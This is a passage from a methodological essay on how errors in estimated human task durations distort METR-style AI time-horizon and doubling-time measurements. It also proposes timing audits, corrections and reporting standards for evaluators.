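How much faster the measured horizon grows depends on the range of task durations. With e = 0.7, r is 0.93 in a wide suite (s = 2.5) and 0.67 in a narrow one (s = 1), so a true doubling time of 7 months would be measured as 6.5 months in the wide suite and 4.7 months in the narrow one. METR's original suite is wide. Durations spread evenly on a log scale over a range of 10,000 to 1 have an s of about 2.7.

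The next table applies this to a model with a true 50% horizon of four hours and a slope b of 1, in a suite whose durations have a geometric mean of one hour. The 80% horizons come from a standard approximation for averaging a logistic curve over a bell curve.

| Durations | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4 h | 60 min | 4.0 |
| Classical error, e = 0.7, wide suite (s = 2.5) | 4 h 28 min | 53 min | 5.1 |
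| Classical error, e = 0.7, narrow suite (s = 1) | 7 h 53 min | 53 min | 9.0 |
| Correct on average given the label, e = 0.7 | 4 h | 53 min | 4.5 |

These results depend on the bell curve. If a suite instead has equally many tasks at every length on the log scale, errors in the middle of the range balance, because a task recorded at one hour is as likely to be a shorter task with too long a duration as a longer task with too short a one. Near the top of the range, too few tasks are longer for the errors to balance, so recorded durations tend to be too long. If true durations are spread evenly on that scale up to 16 hours and e is 1.05, METR's figure for its estimates, a task recorded at 16 hours has a typical true duration of about 7 hours. In such a suite, random error hardly changes the horizons of mid-range models but lengthens those of the strongest ones.

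### Estimates that are correct on average given the label

The last row of the table describes a different kind of random error, known as Berkson error. Here, the true durations of tasks with the same label scatter around that label, and their geometric mean equals it. Among tasks labeled two hours, a model with a true horizon of two hours will succeed on more than half of those that truly take less than two hours and on fewer than half of those that take longer, for an overall success rate of 50%. The 50% horizon and the doubling time therefore stay correct, but the curve still becomes flatter, so the 80% horizon is too short.

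Cautious estimates can have this property. An expert who knows little about a task does best to guess close to the average, so the labels vary less than the true durations. The compressed estimates that language models give for software tickets therefore make progress look slower only if they are more compressed than the models' uncertainty justifies.

One relation covers all these cases except the change of source at a particular length. If a tenfold difference between labels corresponds, on average, to a 10^k-fold difference in true duration, the measured doubling time is k × D. The exponent k is 1/g for a power-law error, r for classical error, and 1 for estimates that are correct on average given the label. The measured trend therefore depends on how true durations vary with the labels, which is not the same as how labels vary with true durations.

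Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the shallow slope of METR's curves can't support the conclusion, argued by several analysts, that an AI agent becomes less likely to fail, per minute of human-equivalent work, the further it gets into a task. If b is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk of failure can produce exactly the same curve, provided that some tasks are riskier than others. Random errors in durations create this kind of mixture because they put tasks of different true lengths under one label.

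Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task instead of the slope. Under assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, the results for five leading models on the older suite are evidence against a falling or constant risk. On the larger suite, the answer depends on how the evaluator obtained the human times.

Even perfectly accurate durations wouldn't make the curves steep, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for models. Kwa and colleagues changed a task of finding a fact in a set of documents by scrambling the file names and giving less information about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report name given in the question, which didn't match the name in the files, and then guessed.

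### METR's tests of its own horizons

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of random error in the durations. They multiplied every duration by a random factor based on the observed spread of baseline times, recalculated the date at which models would reach a one-month horizon, and repeated this 10,000 times. In his later note, Kwa says that the noise had minimal impact on the results.

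This follows from the formula for classical error. Averaging a few timings reduces e to about 0.5, which gives an r of about 0.97 in a suite whose task lengths vary as much as METR's and shortens a doubling time of 7 months to 6.8. But the test gave each task an independent error, so it can't show the effect of an error shared by all the long tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also used only the fastest or only the slowest time for each task that at least two people had completed, and found their results largely unchanged. Always using the fastest time is close to multiplying every duration by the same factor, so it should preserve the trend.

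By March 2026, the best models had horizons close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where random errors in task durations distort the measured horizon more. METR measured the errors in its estimates using tasks that had both successful timings and an estimate made before them. The natural logarithm of the error had a standard deviation of 1.05, compared with 0.78 for a single timing.

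METR then applied SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It created 200 copies of the dataset at each of several levels of added noise and calculated the horizons for each copy. It then fitted a curve to how the horizon changed with the noise and extended the curve backward to estimate the horizon without any noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, it made little difference to the 50% horizon. We would expect this pattern in a suite with tasks at all lengths, where noise strongly affects only models near the top.

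The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. For the best models, METR suggests reducing the horizon by around 30% but can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

SIMEX also assumes that the errors are classical. Adding classical noise can lengthen the horizon whether or not the existing errors are classical, so the rise doesn't show which kind they are. If tasks take as long as METR's estimates on average, at each estimated length, the 50% horizon needs no correction for errors in the estimates, and SIMEX makes it too short. METR could check this on the tasks that have both estimates and timings, by comparing how long people took on tasks with long estimates to the estimates themselves, but its note gives only the size of the scatter.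 METR's noise model also sets the average error to zero, so it doesn't address Cunningham's objection.

As a simpler test, METR lowered every duration above eight hours to eight. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR concludes that extreme overestimates of long tasks aren't responsible for the long horizons. That is reasonable for tasks that really take at least eight hours. But a two-hour task labeled as longer than eight hours is still counted as eight, and one labeled as six hours isn't corrected.

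### The March 2026 correction and other modeling choices

The regularization mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had affected horizons in much the same way as random error in durations. The regularization penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

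METR could correct this mistake exactly, because it knew what the code should have done, but it can't correct errors in durations that way without knowing the true durations. The table compares the correction with the other changes METR tried in March.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep slopes | Down by up to 20% for recent models | Generally up |
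| Capping durations at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Smaller |
| SIMEX correction, usual curve | Down 36% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Up 9% |
| SIMEX correction, same slope for all models | Down 6% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Down 6% |
| Other reasonable success curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Usually down for recent models |

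These percentages can't be added together, because several of the changes correct the same problem. For instance, using a common slope for all models prevents noise from flattening the strongest model's curve by itself. Without the noise correction, the common slope gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, while the usual curve gives 12 hours. With the correction, they give 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes, respectively. If METR is right about the noise, this agreement makes a horizon of seven to eight hours more credible than one of 12.

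METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Its published intervals cover this uncertainty but not errors in the durations. Task choice and duration errors are partly connected. Removing the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because of its high scores on RE-Bench, whose five tasks all have a duration of eight hours by design.

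### The point where model and human reliability cross

A 50% horizon at least uses a fixed success rate. The proposal described earlier to measure models against people's actual reliability replaces this rate with a curve fitted to the success rates of METR's baseliners. The horizon is then the task duration at which this curve crosses the model's and people become more reliable than the model.

The calculation is simplest with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. On a one-minute task, the fitted log-odds are 4.1 for GPT-5 and 2.55 for people. Each doubling of the duration lowers the log-odds by 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.39 for people, so GPT-5's lead of 1.55 shrinks by 0.19 per doubling. The lead disappears after about eight doublings, at 269 minutes using unrounded values. GPT-5's ordinary 50% horizon is 137 minutes.

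The result is unstable when the two slopes are similar, because the calculation divides by the difference between them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the log-odds fall by 0.40 per doubling, almost exactly as fast as people's. Its crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The proposal includes a warning against taking this number seriously.

METR's baseliners had reasons to give up on long tasks, so the proposal also includes a calculation for a more persistent group. The fitted human success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22%. If it were 50%, with the success rate on one-minute tasks unchanged, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. This assumption slightly more than doubles people's success rate on the longest tasks, without changing how fast they work.

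The order of the models also changes. With the original human curve, Claude Opus 4.5 is far ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 440 minutes. With the stronger human curve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is slightly ahead, at 39.4 minutes. The crossing point is a more meaningful measure than the horizon at a fixed success rate, but it can't be determined from METR's human data for models whose reliability declines about as slowly as people's.

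Errors in the durations affect the crossing point much as they affect an ordinary horizon. If every duration doubles, both curves shift together and the crossing point doubles. The crossing point's instability comes from the human success rates, which an ordinary 50% horizon doesn't use.

### Rankings, levels and trends

Most errors in durations don't change how models rank on the same suite. A constant factor or a power-law error can't change the order of the 50% horizons, because it shifts or stretches the log scale equally for every model. If the fit uses one slope for all models, the durations have no effect on the ranking. Such a fit sets each model's horizon so that the predicted number of successes, after weighting, matches the actual number. A longer horizon raises the predicted success rate on every task, so the model with more weighted successes gets the longer horizon.

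METR's published fit gives each model its own slope, so the ranking of models can depend on task durations and on a few surprising failures. In one test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. A model with a strictly better record would therefore rank lower. Underestimating a hard task's duration causes the same problem, because a strong model's failures on it then look like failures on an easy task.

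A common slope avoids this and also predicts results better. METR found that it best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found, using METR's public data, that a common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Small differences between models still mean little. Kwa wrote in a January note for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

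The length of an individual horizon is much less certain. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. For the strongest models, random errors alone could account for a difference of that size. Between 2 and 30 minutes, where success hardly changes with duration, a small change in the duration labels or the results can also move the 50% point a long way. Using a threshold, such as a rule that applies once a model's horizon reaches eight hours, requires more accurate durations than comparing models does.

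The long-run trend is much more robust. By the 2025 paper's figures, o3's horizon of 110 minutes is about 3,300 times GPT-2's horizon of two seconds, or nearly 12 doublings. If o3's true horizon were half as long, there would be one fewer doubling, and a doubling time of seven months would become about 7.7 months. Kwa says it also makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Those values put o3 13.7 or 11.1 doublings above GPT-2, but the doubling time from a line fitted to a dozen models would change less than one calculated from only the first and last.

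The same error matters more for a trend over one year. The sixfold rise in nine months contains only 2.6 doublings, so a factor of two would remove more than a third of them. Kwa acknowledges Cunningham's doubt about 2025 but stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months as one of the paper's main results. Measuring more models with longer horizons won't resolve this doubt if the long tasks keep the same time labels. Timing people on even a few of the tasks between two and 16 hours would show whether the labels are too long or too short on average, and by roughly how much.

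## Checking a set of durations and reporting them

An evaluator can check a set of estimated durations by timing people on a random sample of the tasks, then use the average error in that sample to correct the other estimates. The sample also shows how uncertain the corrected durations still are. METR's and AISI's published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

### Timing a random sample

The evaluator sorts the tasks with estimated durations into bands by length, such as one to four hours, four to eight hours and over eight hours, then picks tasks at random from each band. Choosing tasks because they are convenient to time could give a misleading figure for the error in the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) bases its figure on tasks that happened to have both an estimate and a successful timing. Estimates for tasks that nobody has completed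 may have a different average error.

The people being timed should match the benchmark's reference person and shouldn't see the estimates. The evaluator should keep failed attempts and treat them as censored, because dropping them would make correct estimates of hard tasks look too long.

For each task in the sample, the evaluator subtracts the logarithm of the estimated duration from the logarithm of the timed one. The average of these differences measures the bias, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.7 and 20 tasks, the standard error is 0.7/√20, or 0.157. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.31, in each direction, so 20 timed tasks determine the average bias to within a factor of e^0.31, or about 1.36.

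The standard deviation may well be larger than 0.7. METR measured 1.05 for its own estimates. Timings are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single successful attempt. If the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 and each task has one timing, the differences between estimates and timings have a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 0.78²), or about 1.05, the same as METR's figure.

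| Tasks timed | Uncertainty in the average bias, if differences scatter by 0.7 | If they scatter by 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.85 | Factor of 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| 80 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

Timing many tasks once each measures the average bias more precisely than timing a few tasks repeatedly. Suppose the estimates scatter by 0.7 and the evaluator can collect 60 successful timings. Three timings on each of 20 tasks would determine the bias to within a factor of 1.44, while one timing on each of 60 tasks would determine it to within a factor of 1.30.

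*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this type on a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with the task writers' estimate of 1.70 hours. The audit also found minor problems with the instructions, grading or metadata in 10% of the sample.

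Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but the average estimate for their sample exceeds the average actual time by 0.33 hours, or 24%. They seem to have subtracted the sample's average actual time from 1.82 hours, the average estimate for the whole benchmark. The tasks outside the sample had longer estimates on average, so that comparison mixes the estimators' error with a difference between tasks. An audit has to compare estimates and timings for the same tasks.

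The direction of the error also varies between benchmarks. The APEX-Agents estimates were too long, while SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated far less time for the easiest fixes than METR's baseliners needed. So an evaluator can't apply one benchmark's correction factor to another.

Some benchmark designers time people on a random sample of tasks to describe how much work the tasks involve. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research, seven people worked on a random 30 of the 130 tasks, three to a task. An evaluator would still need durations for the other 100 to calculate a time horizon from all 130.

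### Correcting the remaining tasks

The simplest correction multiplies every estimate by the same factor. For APEX-Agents, the factor would be 1.37/1.70, or 0.81, which lowers the benchmark's average from 1.82 hours to about 1.5. A single factor can't correct an error that grows with task length. For that, the evaluator fits a line to the sample:

log(timed duration) = a + k × log(estimated duration)

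The slope k is the exponent from the previous section that relates labels to true durations.

Each task outside the sample then gets the duration that the line predicts from its estimate. Suppose k is 0.8 and tasks estimated at one hour really take 1.5 hours. The correction then raises short estimates and lowers long ones, so an estimate of 2 hours becomes 2.6 hours, 8 hours becomes 7.9, and 16 hours becomes 13.8.

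This regression has to predict the timed duration from the estimate, because the line then gives the average true duration, on the log scale, of tasks with a given estimate. The corrected durations are right on average for each estimate, so their remaining random errors don't bias the 50% horizon. Predicting the estimates from the timings and then inverting the line would exaggerate the differences between tasks.

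Twenty tasks estimate the slope less precisely than they estimate the average. If the tasks' estimates are spread evenly on the log scale from one to 16 hours and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the slope k extends about 0.38 either way. A measured slope of 0.8 would be consistent with a true slope of 1. With half of the tasks at each end of the range, the interval extends only 0.22 either way, so the evaluator should sample heavily from the shortest and longest bands. A few tasks in the middle are still useful for checking that the relation is straight.

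### Including the remaining uncertainty in the interval

METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping every duration fixed. This partly accounts for independent errors in the durations. If one task labeled four hours really takes two and another takes eight, models' results on them will differ, and the resampled horizons will vary more. A shared error doesn't add this variation. If all the estimates are twice as long as they should be, every resample contains the doubled durations, so the interval is in the wrong place but no wider.

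An interval can shrink while the evidence about durations gets weaker, as happened when METR changed its task suite in January. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. METR attributes this to having more tasks, particularly long ones, but most of the long ones have only estimated durations. The horizon now depends less on which tasks METR chose and more on whether the estimates are right on average.

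To include the shared error, the evaluator repeats the following steps, perhaps 10,000 times:

1. Resample the task families, tasks and runs as usual.
2. Resample the timed tasks from the audit, keeping each task's estimate and timing together, and refit the correction line.
3. Recalculate all the durations that still depend on estimates, using the new line.
4. Fit the time horizon.

The new interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For a doubling time, the evaluator in each round uses the same resampled tasks and the same line for all the models, then fits the trend.

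Using one line per round makes the estimated durations rise and fall together. Multiplying each duration by its own random factor wouldn't have this effect, because independent changes mostly cancel.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, in a range where all the durations are estimates, and resampling tasks alone gives an interval of two to eight hours. After an audit of 20 tasks, the average error in the estimates is still uncertain by a factor of 1.36. Independent uncertainties combine on the log scale as √((log 2)² + (log 1.36)²), so the interval widens to about 1.9 to 8.5 hours. Without an audit, if the average error could plausibly be as large as a factor of 2.5, the interval should be about 1.3 to 12.6 hours. A modest audit therefore removes most of the extra uncertainty and leaves the choice of tasks as the main source of error.

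The same audit would help determine how much of the recent acceleration is real. Suppose 20 timed long tasks show no average error relative to the short ones. Even if all the sixfold growth METR reports over nine months came as models moved from accurately timed tasks to estimated ones, a remaining error of a factor of 1.36 would put the doubling time between 3.0 and 4.2 months. That would rule out errors in the durations as the explanation for growth faster than the old trend, which had a doubling time of seven months.

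### Why long tasks stay untimed

Timing long tasks properly takes many hours of work, mainly because so many people fail. If half of the attempts on a 16-hour task succeed, an evaluator who wants three successes needs about six attempts, or 96 hours of work if each attempt runs to full length. Twenty such tasks would take 1,920 hours, about three quarters of the 2,529 hours of human work that Kwa and colleagues used for their entire paper. After six attempts each, about a third of the tasks would still have fewer than three successes, and the shortfall would be larger on the many long tasks where Kwa and colleagues report success rates below 50%.

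We can estimate the cost from the pay rates in METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for baseliners. It offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses based on the average time baseliners take to finish the task. Anyone who succeeded would get $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest would get another $100 per hour. For the 16-hour task, the six attempts would cost $9,600 in basic pay, the three success bonuses $2,400 and the speed bonus $1,600. The total is $13,600 per task, or $272,000 for 20 tasks.

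METR also asked, in an older call for new tasks titled *Bounty*, for tasks that would cost at least $1,000, and ideally more than $5,000, to have a contractor complete. At the rate of $100 to $200 an hour given in *Bounty*, $5,000 pays for 25 to 50 hours. Tasks this long are the most useful for measuring strong models, but one successful timing costs as much as dozens of timings of short tasks.

Lower pay rates make human timings look more affordable. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of office documents, estimates that a controlled study of 110 tasks would cost $4,950, at three hours per task and $15 an hour. The estimate covers one person per task and leaves out platform fees. The benchmark's designers still didn't run the study. At METR's basic rate, the same 330 hours would cost $33,000.

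Auditing a sample of tasks takes much less work than timing all of them. Suppose an evaluator picks five tasks at each of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours and collects one success per task, with half of the attempts failing. This takes about 300 hours and, at METR's rates, costs about $52,500 including bonuses. If the differences between the natural logs of the estimated and measured times have a standard deviation of 1.05, the audit determines the average bias to within a factor of 1.58 with 95% confidence. It can't determine any single task's duration accurately, but a horizon depends more on whether the estimates are right on average.

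### What to report for each task

A reader can't check or reuse durations without knowing how the evaluator got them. The table lists the minimum a report should state, using an invented task as an example.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Duration source | Expert estimate of 10 hours, made before anyone attempted the task | Different sources have different errors |
| Reference person | Security engineer with five years' experience, new to this code | Someone who already knows the code may be many times faster |
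| Attempts and successes | Successes after 9 and 14 hours; failures after 3 and 8 hours | Other researchers can decide how to treat failures |
| Start and stop rule | From opening the instructions to submitting a correct answer, excluding breaks | Reading takes up much of the time on short tasks |
| AI tools allowed | None, but internet access allowed | AI help can shorten the work |

A sentence or two can often cover these details for a whole suite. METR's advertisement, for example, says that baseliners may use the internet but not language models, and may take breaks, during which the clock stops.

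A start and stop rule matters even when software records the times. For the office-document benchmark, annotators' working times came from Google Drive's activity log. Any gap of more than an hour between edits counted as a break, and the working time was the sum of the remaining sessions. Under this rule, a 50-minute lunch in the middle of a session counts as work, and 70 minutes of reading without an edit counts as a break.

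Published guidance on human baselines covers much of the same information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. When a test includes a human comparison, they want the report to state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them
- their scores, with the uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test
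- how much time they had, how much they used, what resources were available and how the evaluator motivated them.

This information has to be in the report itself, even if another organization ran the human tests. The same rule would be useful for time horizons, since evaluators often take durations from someone else's dataset. If there is no human comparison, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to explain why, for example with a rough estimate of the cost, and to give another way to interpret the results.

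They refer readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for more guidance on human baselines. Following that work, they recommend calculating before the study how many participants it needs (a power calculation). The table of audit sizes above serves a similar purpose for durations.

The standard treats human performance as a score, so for time horizons it also needs to cover the source of each task's duration, the rule for stopping the clock and how failed attempts affect the duration. Companies also don't yet report everything it recommends. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

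METR releases its analysis code and raw data, and describes its baseliners and sources of durations in general terms. Researchers have separated the measured tasks from the estimated ones. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* objects that the public table has only one duration per task, which is too little to model the errors well. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included failed attempts, so some records of individual attempts must be available. Listing every attempt's time and outcome next to the task's final duration would let other researchers apply the survival estimates and resampling described here.

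### Signs of a weak horizon

A horizon may depend on very few tasks even when the suite has hundreds. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because its failures on all the tasks between two and four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

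A few long tasks can also raise a horizon, as RE-Bench did for Claude Opus 4.6. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of them and 86% of the time on the fourth. METR's web page plots every task in the suite with each model's success rate, so a reader can count how many tasks lie near a model's horizon. A reader with the raw data can also remove one family of tasks at a time and see how far the horizon moves.

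An evaluator can find some errors without new timings by checking the order of the durations. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's dataset gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. One such reversal doesn't discredit a suite, because if a hard version takes twice as long as an easy one and the two estimates have independent errors with the scatter METR measured, they will be in the wrong order about a third of the time. But an evaluator who had compared the two versions directly should have noticed the mistake, and many reversals would suggest that nobody had made these comparisons.

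Readers should also check whether the source of the durations changes with task length, because that can make steady progress look like acceleration. In METR's January suite, people had timed 71% of all the tasks but only 16% of those lasting eight hours or more. Refitting the horizons with only the timed tasks is a useful check if enough of those tasks are long.

Another weakness is relying on one dataset for every estimate, as Peters's first hacking study does with the Cybench times and BRIDGE does with the METR durations. A reader can trace each set of durations back to the people who were timed. If two horizons depend on timings of the same people, an error in those timings affects both.
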